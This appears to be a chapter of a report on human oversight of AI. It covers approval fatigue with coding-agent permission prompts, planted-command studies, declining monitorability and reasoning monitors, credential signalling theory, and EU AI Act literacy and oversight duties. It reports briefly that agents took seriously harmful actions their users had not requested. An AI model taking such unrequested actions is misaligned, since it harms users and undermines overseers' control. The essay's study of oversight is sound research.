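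The person in this story who might have gained most from a short course is the manager. The company had no dedicated safety manager, and the head of operations, who covered the role, had no experience in safety management. A decent course in AI governance would explain that people monitor reliable automation badly, which is worth knowing before you take away the second operator. (Whether it would have outweighed the wish to run more cars is another matter.)

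When testing resumed in December 2018, the company had put a second person back in the car, left Volvo's emergency braking on and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera chimed and sent a report to a supervisor. The company also expanded its training to cover distraction and fatigue, and cut the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. Because it made these changes together, its later safety record could not show how much the extra training contributed.

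### Approving an AI agent's commands

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a computer to complete a task. An unsafe command can delete a database or publish private code, so developers have often made the agent ask first. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked its users to approve every command and file change. This led to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

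Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic figures reported in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe and even a perfect overseer might approve 97% of them. Testing whether people notice dangerous commands requires planting some among the requests.

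Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid professional testers in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. A separate classifier, which automatically reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

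The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that decline may be because people who click fast get through more requests, and so make up more of the later group. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers rejected, so it is unclear whether they became worse at telling safe commands from dangerous ones or just more willing to approve everything.

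There are other reasons for caution. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and Anthropic sells the product that contains the automated check. The experiment also had no group with special training, so it can't show what a course would have added. Still, a course would have to be remarkably effective to raise people who answer dozens or hundreds of these requests a day from 5% to anything like 89%.

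Having a person review the commands that passed the automated check would not have helped much either. The check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those.

### What experienced users do instead

Experienced users approve fewer of an agent's actions one by one, but they interrupt it more often. In an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% as they gained experience, Resilient Cyber reports. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%, according to the Greek Courier's reprint of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

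Anthropic's explanation is that users change strategy. In Baum and Laux's terms for operators, users start out approving each output and later watch a system that carries on unless they stop it. That may well be sensible, since watching where a task is heading could reveal more than reading commands in isolation. But the figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, a trend that The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* mentions.

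According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off the approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. In August the company made the automated check the default on most of its subscription plans, which changed the tool instead of the person, as the traffic light that helped the Lahore doctors had done.

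Anthropic supports the decision with data from sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

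Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Many of these rejections presumably reflect the user's preferences rather than errors in the plan. Even so, they suggest that people pay attention when they have only a few decisions to make and enough context to make them. An employer can arrange that without sending anyone on a course.

### More work than one person can check

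AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In a November 2026 letter to the British prime minister, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described how this affects the people overseeing the agents. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post on the letter, each OpenAI researcher directs almost six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day early in the year.

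If those researchers did nothing but check, they would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work, down from two hours at the start of the year. Nobody can properly review an hour of unfamiliar work in ten minutes, whatever certificates they hold, so the researchers have to choose what to look at. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when necessary, but reviews each action when the work affects other teams.

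The workshops in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* put experts in a similar position. Psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as focusing on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses.

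The same paper summarises four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise risks, control over one's own actions (which fatigue can undermine), and the intention to do the job properly. The Tempe operator had a steering wheel and three weeks of training, so she met the first two. Courses mostly supply knowledge, while staffing, working hours, supervision and incentives have more influence on the other three conditions.

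### How long a syllabus lasts

A course on supervising coding agents written in early 2026 would have devoted much of its time to permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced an automated check for these requests as a preview on 24 March, and the check became the default on 14 August. The course's central task had become optional in less than five months, whereas the AIGP credential is valid for two years.

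AI systems are changing in ways that make them harder to supervise. AISI calls a system monitorable to the extent that people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from AISI's tests of frontier models that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. One common technique is to have another AI model check an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble, which works only while that reasoning is informative. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood, so a course on them would be teaching unsettled material.

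Some content stays useful much longer. Skitka's findings on automation bias are more than 20 years old, but they would have helped Uber's managers in 2017 and users of coding agents in 2026. A lesson on why people stop checking reliable systems could probably stay in a syllabus for decades.

The lessons that improved people's judgement mostly taught them to look for specific flaws, which change with every new model. The content that stays current longest therefore seems to help least with detection. This pattern rests on a handful of small studies, but if it holds, a certificate that lasts for years should cover only the durable content and leave the rest to employers.

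### Recognising an impossible job

Training may still help overseers in poor conditions. Part of their competence is to recognise when the conditions make oversight impossible and to say so, and a course could teach that.

The course should teach overseers to measure their working conditions, because they are poor judges of their own failures. The clinicians who read knee scans denied that the AI had misled them, and someone approving a fiftieth command probably feels as careful as they did at the first. Overseers could learn to time a proper check, multiply that by the number of outputs, and compare the result with the length of a shift. They could also find out whether they have the authority to stop the system and how much warning it gives before they must act, which in Tempe was 0.2 seconds.

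They could also learn how to be useful when they can't check everything. Suppose that 8 of the 82 grades in the workshop had been wrong. An overseer who spent a minute each checking 20 grades chosen at random would have had about a 90% chance of finding at least one error. That would justify reporting that the system was unreliable, although about six wrong grades would remain. Reporting "I checked 20 and found two errors" is more useful than approving all 82 without checking them properly.

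Whether speaking up achieves anything depends on the organisation. Before the crash, Uber's group encouraged operators to report their own violations and one another's. It did not introduce a system through which any employee could raise a safety concern and ask for testing to stop until after the crash. An operator who objected to driving alone in 2017 would have been questioning a decision management had made in order to run more cars. The EU AI Act requires overseers to have authority and support as well as training, and an overseer who reports an impossible workload needs that authority and support.

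No experiment appears to have tested whether a course can teach this kind of judgement, though one would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give trained and untrained overseers a series of workloads, some manageable and some not, and ask which they would accept responsibility for. They would have to count false alarms here too, because an overseer could catch every unmanageable workload by rejecting all of them.

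## When credentials multiply: signals, inflation and legitimacy

A title might help an overseer who reports an impossible workload to be taken seriously, even if the course behind it taught nothing. Credentials can earn their holders more money, and win approval for the organisations that employ them, without making anyone better at the job. Economists and sociologists have studied both effects since the 1970s.

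### A credential that teaches nothing

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot see how productive applicants are before hiring them. Some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Both kinds can get education of length y, which in this example adds nothing to their work. Counting time and effort as well as money, this education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones only y/2, because the more productive workers find studying easier.

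Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who holds a credential of length y and 1 to everyone else. The table shows what a worker has left after buying the credential. A worker who doesn't buy it has 1.

| Length y | Less productive worker | More productive worker | Who buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | Both |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Only the more productive |
| 3 | −1 | 0.5 | Nobody |

Less productive workers skip the credential when 2 − y is below 1, so y must be more than 1. More productive workers get it when 2 − y/2 is above 1, so y must be less than 2. Any length between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, and the employer can pay each worker according to their productivity even though nobody has learned anything.

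At 0.5 everyone buys the credential, so the employer learns nothing from it. Once the employer notices, pay for holders falls to the average, which is 1.5 if there are equal numbers of each kind. But if the employer assumes that anyone without the credential must be worth 1, people will still buy a slightly shorter one. A credential of length 0.4 leaves the less productive workers with 1.1 and the others with 1.3, more than the 1 they would get without it, so everyone buys it even though it doesn't distinguish between them. Spence concluded that there can be "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information".

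A certificate of completion for a course lasting a day or two is close to this case, since almost anyone who enrols will get it and it takes a careless person little more effort than a careful one. Teaching online may make this worse. *The More Abstract the Better?*, an economics paper on signalling, suggests that online education may reduce the effort required relatively more for the less able. An AI assistant that summarises the reading and drafts the coursework could well have the same effect.

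A hard exam can restore the difference in cost without lengthening the course. Suppose a hypothetical exam costs 600 dollars a try. If good candidates pass 80% of the time and weak ones 20%, they will spend an average of 750 and 3,000 dollars respectively to pass. A credential worth 2,000 dollars to its holder would then attract the good candidates and deter the weak ones. If the pass rates are 95% and 85%, the average costs are about 630 and 705 dollars, so almost any credential that attracts good candidates will also attract weak ones. The issuer also has to limit retakes, because if the credential is worth 5,000 dollars, weak candidates will keep trying even when the exam is hard. The IAPP gives no pass rate for the AIGP, so an employer cannot tell which of these exams it resembles.

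A harder exam helps only if people who would do the job badly find it harder to pass. Spence points out that a signal can be easier to acquire for people with one ability but not for people with another, so a credential may be informative for some jobs and not for others. An exam on AI law and risk frameworks is easiest for people who read quickly and remember rules. If those people are no better than others at noticing a missed bleed on a head scan, a harder exam will only select better readers. The airport screeners' test, by contrast, is easiest for people who are good at finding guns in X-ray images, which is the ability the employer wants to measure.

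The model also gives a reason not to make credentials as long and difficult as possible. A credential of length 1.9 separates workers no better than one of 1.1, but leaves the more productive with 1.05 instead of 1.45. With equal numbers of each kind and no credentials, everyone would earn 1.5, so signalling makes both kinds worse off. Spence accepted that an economy gains from putting the right people in the right jobs, but the example leaves this gain out. For oversight it could be the main benefit of credentials, since a hospital has a strong interest in knowing which of its staff catch errors.

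### What employers pay for

Wages offer a rough test of whether credentials teach skills or only signal diligence. If a credential teaches a skill, it should raise pay mostly in jobs that use that skill, and a second credential should raise pay again. If it only signals diligence, the first credential should raise pay in any job and the second should add little.

*The market value of non-degree credentials* (Levy Yeyati, Seyal and Henn, 2025) compared credentials across 37.7 million American résumés. Certifications, which usually involve an exam, brought repeated wage gains, but only if they were relevant to the holder's job. Certificates and badges (digital tokens for small achievements) brought a single gain whether or not they were relevant. The gains from certifications therefore looked more like a return to skill, and those from certificates more like the effect of a signal. Across all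 types, a first relevant credential was associated with 3.8% higher wages and a first irrelevant one with 1.8%. Each further relevant credential added about 1%, while further irrelevant ones added nothing or were associated with lower pay.

This is mildly good news for AI credentials that require an exam, if the holder's job calls for what the exam covers. But the gains went mainly to people early in their careers or without a degree. Experienced workers gained almost nothing from each additional credential. The lawyers and auditors who buy AI governance certifications are mostly experienced workers.

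The pattern doesn't settle whether certifications build skill. The researchers judged a credential's relevance by how common it was in an occupation, not by what it taught. A certification could also raise pay in a relevant job because clients or regulators like to see it, even if it adds no skill. And people choose which credentials to list on their résumés, so the data may be incomplete.

Comparisons that don't adjust for education, occupation or other factors show much larger earnings gaps. *Nondegree Credentials Linked to 16.4% Higher Earnings, Census Bureau Says* (2026) reports that full-time workers with a certification, licence or certificate had median earnings 16.4% above those of workers without one. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a raw gap of about 35% for certifications and licences, and an adjusted estimate of 5% to 8% for licences. Much of the raw gap probably reflects differences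 between people who get credentials and people who don't.

Spence's model also requires employers to learn, after hiring, what credential holders are worth and to revise their offers accordingly. A sales manager learns this within a few months, but the employer of an AI overseer may never learn it, because the errors the overseer misses go unnoticed. The employer can therefore keep trusting a worthless certificate for years without seeing any evidence against it.

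### More titles and more holders

The American sociologist Randall Collins argued in *The Credential Society* (1979) that employers had raised their educational requirements far faster than jobs had become harder. He thought people learned most of their skills at work, and that credentials were more like a currency for getting good jobs. When more people hold a diploma, it is worth less, so employers ask for a higher one and people study longer to get the same job. As with the workers in Spence's model, no individual can safely refuse a credential that everyone else has.

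If AI certificates follow this pattern, a short one will first set an applicant apart, then become normal, and finally become a minimum requirement to which employers add another. All of this can happen without anyone checking whether certificate holders oversee AI systems better.

The number of credentials offered in the United States is growing. Credential Engine, a non-profit that catalogues them, counted 1,850,034 different credentials from nearly 135,000 providers in *Counting Credentials 2025* (2025). That total includes school diplomas and a few thousand micro-credentials, which the table leaves out.

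| Type | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Badges | 430,272 | 1,022,028 |
| Certificates | 330,830 | 486,352 |
| Degrees | 238,271 | 264,099 |
| Occupational licences | 12,152 | 14,331 |
| Certifications | 7,051 | 6,892 |
| All credentials | 1,076,358 | 1,850,034 |

Badges and certificates account for 97% of the increase, while the number of certifications fell slightly. So the growth was in the kinds of credential that behave like signals in the wage data. Some of the growth is not real, because more of the companies that host badges answered the 2025 survey.

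A count of titles is better evidence that employers cannot know what most of the titles mean than it is of inflation in Collins's sense, which depends on how many people hold credentials. An employer learns what a certificate is worth by hiring several people who have it, and with 1.85 million credentials in circulation, few employers will do that for any particular one.

*Companies invent credentials without proof they pay off* (Butrymowicz, 2026) investigated IronCircle, which ran cybersecurity courses under the names of American universities. The company had promised students a voucher worth about 400 dollars for CompTIA's Security+ exam, which employers in the field recognise, but in 2025 it quietly stopped handing the vouchers out. When one student asked for his, an adviser recommended IronCircle's own new credential and said it aligned with the CompTIA exam. CompTIA's spokesman had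 never heard of the credential and thought the course was probably not enough to pass the real test. IronCircle shut down in June 2026. Nothing prevents a company from doing the same with AI oversight, where employers have no long-established exam to compare a new credential with.

The Burning Glass Institute, a workforce research non-profit, has tried to measure which credentials pay off. Using its data, the American Enterprise Institute's *Holding New Credentials Accountable for Outcomes* (2025) reported that 12% of credentials deliver significant wage gains. The best tenth were worth nearly 5,000 dollars a year. The Washington Times (2025) explains that "significant" meant a gain of at least 10% that holders would not otherwise have had, and that only 18% of holders were likely to get any rise.

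The institute's newer analysis, *Measuring What Matters* (Andreason, Rao and colleagues, 2026), is more favourable. It used data on over 10 million workers and also counted credentials that helped people enter a field or move up later. On that measure about one in three succeeds, compared with one in eight on wages alone, but 69% still offered minimal value. Credentials with low initial returns doubled in value over five years, while those with high returns levelled off.

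Workshift, a publication on education and work, reports that experts have cautioned US states against relying on the institute's data. None of these figures is specific to AI credentials, and demand for AI skills could put those credentials above the average. Still, the figures suggest that someone offered an unfamiliar certificate, with no evidence about its results, should start by assuming that it probably does little for its holder's career.

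### Structures adopted for approval

An employer may want certified staff for reasons other than their skill. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, professions and procedures because society regards them as proper. A company with a recognised safety programme looks rational and avoids claims of negligence, whether or not the programme makes anyone safer. The legitimacy it gains brings money and customers and improves its chance of survival.

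The approved structure often gets in the way of the work, so organisations keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. The organisation chart and policies stay in place for outsiders to see, while staff do the job however they can. Close inspection would expose the gap, so managers avoid it and rely on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith". Outsiders often cooperate, because an accreditor or government agency finds it easier to accept a credential at face value than to watch people work.

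The theory predicts that an organisation that appoints AI overseers to win approval will want them to hold certificates but will not want to test them with planted errors. A certificate can only help the organisation before a regulator or a court, whereas test records might show that its overseers miss a third of the errors.

Ben Green makes a related case against government policy in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals that call for people to oversee algorithms in areas such as sentencing and welfare. The policies depend on people being able to do this, but Green found that most of the evidence suggests they cannot do it reliably. He argues that requiring oversight then does harm, because it makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can point to the human who has the last word, and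 blame that person when a decision goes wrong.

Green would require an agency to justify in writing its use of an algorithm for high-stakes decisions and to show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Under such a rule, a trial with planted errors would be much stronger evidence than a training certificate.

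Green reads the research somewhat pessimistically. People catch some errors, and the clinicians who read knee scans usually kept their correct answer when the AI was wrong. But a law that treats a human reviewer as sufficient protection works only if the reviewer catches nearly all errors, and no experiment on training has come close to that.

Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at the Data & Society institute, examined press coverage of several accidents with automated systems in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of an Air France Airbus in 2009. Elish found that people tended to blame an operator who had only limited control. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, summarises the moral crumple zone as protecting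 the technological system at the expense of the nearest operator.

The test car crash in Tempe partly fits this description because the operator took much of the blame for a badly designed system. But she also had a real chance to prevent the crash, so limited control is only part of the explanation.

A certificate could shift more blame onto the overseer. When a decision harms someone, the employer can say that the certified overseer was trained, knew about automation bias and approved the output anyway, even if she had only 15 seconds to decide. In that case, the certificate would have done nothing for the person harmed. Overseers therefore have reason to be wary of accepting a title without the time and authority that should go with it.

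In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) gave that name, modelled on greenwashing, to language that puts an AI system in the best light by mentioning a "human in the loop" without saying what the human does. Europe's data protection law creates an incentive for such language, because some of its protections apply only to decisions "based solely on automated processing", and a company can escape them by adding a person to the process.

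Wilson and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to reduce performance where the AI was better than the people and improve it where the people were better. If that holds, a human reviewer will help less as AI systems improve, which is when organisations may most want to advertise having one.

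When somebody claims that a deployed system has a human in the loop, *Humanwashing* suggests asking what effect the human has and whether any work demonstrates it. If no effect is evident, the claim is probably humanwashing, although a company may have good overseers whom it has never tested. Wilson and colleagues did not count how many companies make empty claims. The same question works well for credentials, because saying that overseers are certified does not show what effect they have.

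### Whether the paperwork changes the work

Some other formal structures do change practice in organisations. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, comparing those that had adopted ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management, with a matched group. Adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Meyer and Rowan would expect the business results if the certificate impresses customers, though better management would produce them too. The small change in safety is a reason to doubt that ISO/IEC 42001, the equivalent standard for AI, will make AI systems much safer.

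Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, compared programmes that American employers use to bring more women and Black people into management. Diversity training was among the least effective. Making specific people responsible for the outcome worked best, and training worked better in organisations that had done this. The study was not randomised, but the result matches the oversight cases. Compulsory phishing courses left click rates almost unchanged. Uber's phone ban was a clear case of decoupling, since supervisors rarely checked before the crash whether operators obeyed it.

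Airport screening is the best example of a formal structure that stays close to the work. Certification is a formality of the sort Meyer and Rowan describe, but screeners are also repeatedly tested with planted threats to see whether they can do the job. Credentials are evidently compatible with competence, but the two are easily separated when no one measures performance on the job itself.

### What legitimacy is good for

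Meyer and Rowan suggested that people who publicly commit to a structure may act in good faith to make it work. They took no position on the overall effect of ceremony.

For an overseer, the most valuable form of legitimacy is standing. A junior clerk who wants to stop a credit model has to persuade a manager who wants it running, which is much easier with a recognised title, a published code of conduct and a rule that certified staff may halt the system. The title can help even if the exam taught nothing, because it changes what other people will accept from its holder. It only works if the employer has granted the power to halt the system. Without that power, a sense of duty may only lead people to resign, as it seems to have done among the investment advisers.

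A weak credential can also spread a common vocabulary. If the lawyer, the engineer and the nurse all know what "automation complacency" means, the nurse can report it by name and expect the others to understand. This benefit grows with the number of holders, so Spence's argument that a credential held by everyone is uninformative does not apply to it. An employer learns little from a basic driving licence about who drives best, yet most people are glad that other drivers had to pass the test. The comparison applies only to credentials that teach something or keep out people who cannot do the job at all.

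### How to tell

The two accounts predict different things, so researchers could find out which describes AI credentials better.

| What to observe | If credentials mainly legitimise | If they improve oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in ordinary work | Certified and uncertified operators do equally well | Certified operators catch more, with no more false alarms |
| Customers, insurers and regulators | They favour organisations with certificates, whatever the results | They favour organisations whose overseers do well |
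| The overseer's job after certification | Same workload and same authority | More time per output, or a new power to stop the system |
| Organisations that could cheaply test their overseers | They avoid it | They do it and act on the results |

The first two rows matter most, but only together, because a certificate that changes nothing and that nobody rewards is merely useless. The timing of purchases is weaker evidence, because a rush of enrolments before a legal deadline may be for show or may mean that the deadline pushed companies into doing something worthwhile.

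Meyer and Rowan proposed an experiment that would suit the second row: asking banks how much they would lend to companies that differ only in their formal structures. A modern version could show procurement officers three bids for the same AI service. One would mention certified overseers, one would report that the overseers caught 85% of planted errors, and one would include neither. If the officers preferred the certificate to the measured result, they would be rewarding the appearance of competence over evidence of it.

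Planted errors would be an unfair test for people with a governance certificate, because their job is to design the oversight. Researchers would have to compare organisations instead. They could take companies with and without certified governance staff, ask each whether it can shut down an AI system in an incident, as ISACA's poll did, and then ask for a demonstration. Companies that pay for certificates may have been more careful from the start, so the fairest comparison would follow the same companies before and after their staff took the exam.

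## The EU AI Act's duties on AI literacy and human oversight

How much an organisation gains from certified staff depends partly on what regulators ask to see. Under the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, people who work with AI on an organisation's behalf should become literate in it, and people who oversee high-risk systems must be competent to do so. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It softened the literacy duty and postponed the oversight duties by 12 to 16 months.

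### The literacy duty before and after July 2026

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the Act applies to providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use one professionally. A hospital that buys a tool for reading head scans is a deployer. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) explains in *AI literacy* that the duty covers organisations of any size, chatbots as well as specialised systems, and contractors as well as employees.

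The definition of AI literacy, reprinted in EduVerse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, covers the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. This definition is broad enough to include catching an AI system's errors but does not mention doing so, so a clerk could meet it without ever having rejected a wrong credit score.

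The original Article 4, quoted in Whittaker's *AI literacy*, required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to drop this duty. In slides defending the proposal to member states, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission called the duty "vaguely formulated" and pointed out that companies could still face fines for breaching it. The final regulation kept a weaker duty on companies.

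| | Original Article 4 | Commission's 2025 proposal | Article 4 since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a duty | Providers and deployers | The Commission and member states | Providers and deployers, with support from the Commission and member states |
| What they must do | Take measures to ensure literacy | Encourage companies to ensure it | Take measures to support its development |
| Level of literacy | "Sufficient", with no definition | No binding level | No specific level for any individual |

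The European Union said it made the change because stakeholders had reported that a strict obligation did not suit every kind of organisation, and because data showed that it added to the burden on companies, particularly small ones.

The revised Article 4 changes the goal that employers' AI literacy measures must serve. Previously, a regulator could ask whether an employer had tried to bring its staff up to the level their work required. Now it can ask only whether the employer's measures support learning, given the staff's education and experience, the context, and the people affected by the system. MuchSkills' *The EU just started enforcing AI Act Article 4*, a vendor article, describes the change as a move from an obligation of result to an obligation of effort. This overstates the difference, because the words "to their best extent" already limited the old duty to effort.

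The new text also states that employers need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". A regulator could still argue that a useless measure, such as a training video that staff play without paying attention, supports nobody's development. To support this argument, it would need evidence of the video's effect, which employers rarely collect.

### What the Commission and the Board still have to do

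The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply with Article 4. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must adopt recommendations that set out common objectives. The regulation sets no deadline for either.

According to data.europa.eu, the Commission already has examples of literacy practices in a repository, which it collected through two surveys. The AI Board met on 18 November 2026 (European Commission, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, 2026) but does not appear to have published its recommendations on literacy yet.

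A collection of company practices does not show whether those practices work. The European think tank interface reports that there is no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 requires. It adds that employers' training focuses mostly on productivity. If the Commission's examples describe courses without their results, companies will copy the courses without anyone learning whether they work.

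The Board must take account of European competence frameworks, and the regulation mentions one for citizens and one for primary and secondary schools. interface argues that workplaces also need a way to turn such frameworks into measures for different jobs. It proposes three tiers of training, based on how someone interacts with AI and what the consequences are, and wants organisations to evaluate whether the training works. Under this proposal, a clerk who signs off on loans would at least be trained differently from a colleague who uses a chatbot to draft emails.

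AI literacy certificates may spread through schools. Euronews' *EU plans to deliver 'AI literacy' certificates to students* (2026) reported on plans for them. Two weeks later, the Council of the EU's *Equipping Europeans for the age of AI* (2026) announced conclusions on AI skills for people at all stages of life. If students later bring these certificates to work, employers will have another credential to interpret.

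### Five abilities for overseers

The oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, and Article 14 places the first of them on the provider. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must also build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

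- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe stop

Awareness of automation bias is the ability best suited to a short course. A trainer can explain it in an hour and check understanding with a few questions. But knowing about the bias does not always prevent it. The students in Skitka's study still followed 43% of the wrong advice after learning about the bias.

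The provision on automation bias also covers only over-reliance. An overseer who rejected every output would avoid automation bias, but patients would suffer if some of those outputs had correctly flagged bleeds. A regulator could still object to such an overseer, because Article 14's general aim is to minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The other four abilities depend heavily on the system. A loan officer can interpret a score of 0.7 only if the provider has explained what the score measures. In the Tempe crash, the alert came a fifth of a second before impact, so no training could have enabled an operator to respond to it. This dependence makes it sensible to place the duty on the provider, but it also limits what a deployer can achieve by sending staff on a course.

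Langer and colleagues point out that there is still no clear standard for judging whether oversight is effective, whether overseers recognise automation bias, or whether they understand a system's limits well enough. Research on other laws that require human oversight suggests that such requirements are particularly hard to test.

### When two people must check

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a system that searches camera footage for a wanted person's face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match can do great harm in those fields.

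A second reviewer can make the review of matches much more accurate. Suppose one reviewer accepts 30% of false matches and rejects 10% of true ones. If two such reviewers judge independently and both must agree, they accept 9% of false matches (0.3 × 0.3) and reject 19% of true ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Their combined d', a measure of how well they distinguish true matches from false ones, is 2.22, compared with 1.81 for one reviewer, so the pair is not merely more cautious.

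The gain shrinks if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. The probability that both accept a false match is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is the probability that one reviewer accepts it and r is the correlation between their errors. With p at 30%, the pair accepts 9% of false matches if r is 0, about 20% if r is 0.5, and 30% if r is 1. In the last case the second reviewer adds nothing.

Two people who see the same blurred image and the same confident suggestion from an AI system will probably make some of the same mistakes. In Skitka's crew study, adding a second crew member did not reduce errors of omission or commission. The Act's requirement that two people verify a match separately should help if the second reviewer does not know what the first decided. Training certificates don't show how often two reviewers make the same mistakes, but an employer could estimate this by planting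 false matches and counting how often both reviewers accept the same one.

### The deployer's duty to appoint competent people

Article 26(2) is the requirement most relevant to short credentials. Deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act lists competence and training separately, which suggests that proof of training is not by itself proof of competence. Authority and support depend on the employer, so a course cannot provide them.

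The 2026 amendment did not change this paragraph. The statement that employers need not guarantee any level of literacy applies only to Article 4, so an employer could not cite it to justify having someone without the necessary competence oversee a high-risk system.

Article 26(2) does not refer to Article 4, and a radiologist who oversees an AI system that reads scans needs to be able to read scans, which goes well beyond AI literacy. However, the German engineering association VDE, in its overview of deployers' duties, explains the competence required by Article 26(2) as competence "according to Art. 4". If courts agreed, the softer literacy duty might weaken the stricter oversight duty.

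Other parts of Article 26 would help a deployer find out how well its overseers perform. The European Commission's copy of the article requires deployers to monitor the system and to suspend its use if they have reason to think it may present a risk as defined in Article 79. They must also keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, if those logs are under their control. Logs that recorded each output and the overseer's response would show how often overseers overrode the system and how long they took. Over six months, an overseer with a steady flow of work would also see enough planted errors for a usable score.

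Financial institutions that follow EU rules on internal governance count as having met the duty to monitor the system. Article 26(2) still requires them to appoint competent overseers, and this covers a clerk who signs off on a credit model's decisions.

### When the duties apply and what a breach costs

| Duty | Applies from | Maximum fine named in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | 2 February 2025, with the new wording since 27 July 2026 | None named |
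| Articles 14 and 26, for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |

The higher maximum applies to large companies, and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million, and a recruitment agency with a turnover of €10 million a fine of up to €300,000.

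Many systems will be exempt from the oversight duties for longer than the table suggests. If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies only once the system's design has changed significantly. The European Union explains that putting one unit on the market before the date is enough, so the provider can keep selling unchanged units of the same model afterwards. A company that used a hiring tool launched in November 2027 might never have to appoint competent overseers for it. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the system does not change.

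The Commission may also limit Article 14 for AI in some regulated products, if product law already offers equivalent protection. It has until August 2027 to decide which products qualify. This power does not cover Article 26, so a hospital would still have to appoint competent overseers.

The current Article 99, reprinted in EduVerse's *Remedies and penalties*, sets a fine of €15 million or 3% for breaches of certain duties, including those of providers and deployers of high-risk systems, but not for breaches of Article 4. However, member states must set penalties for any infringement of the Act, so national law can still punish a breach of Article 4.

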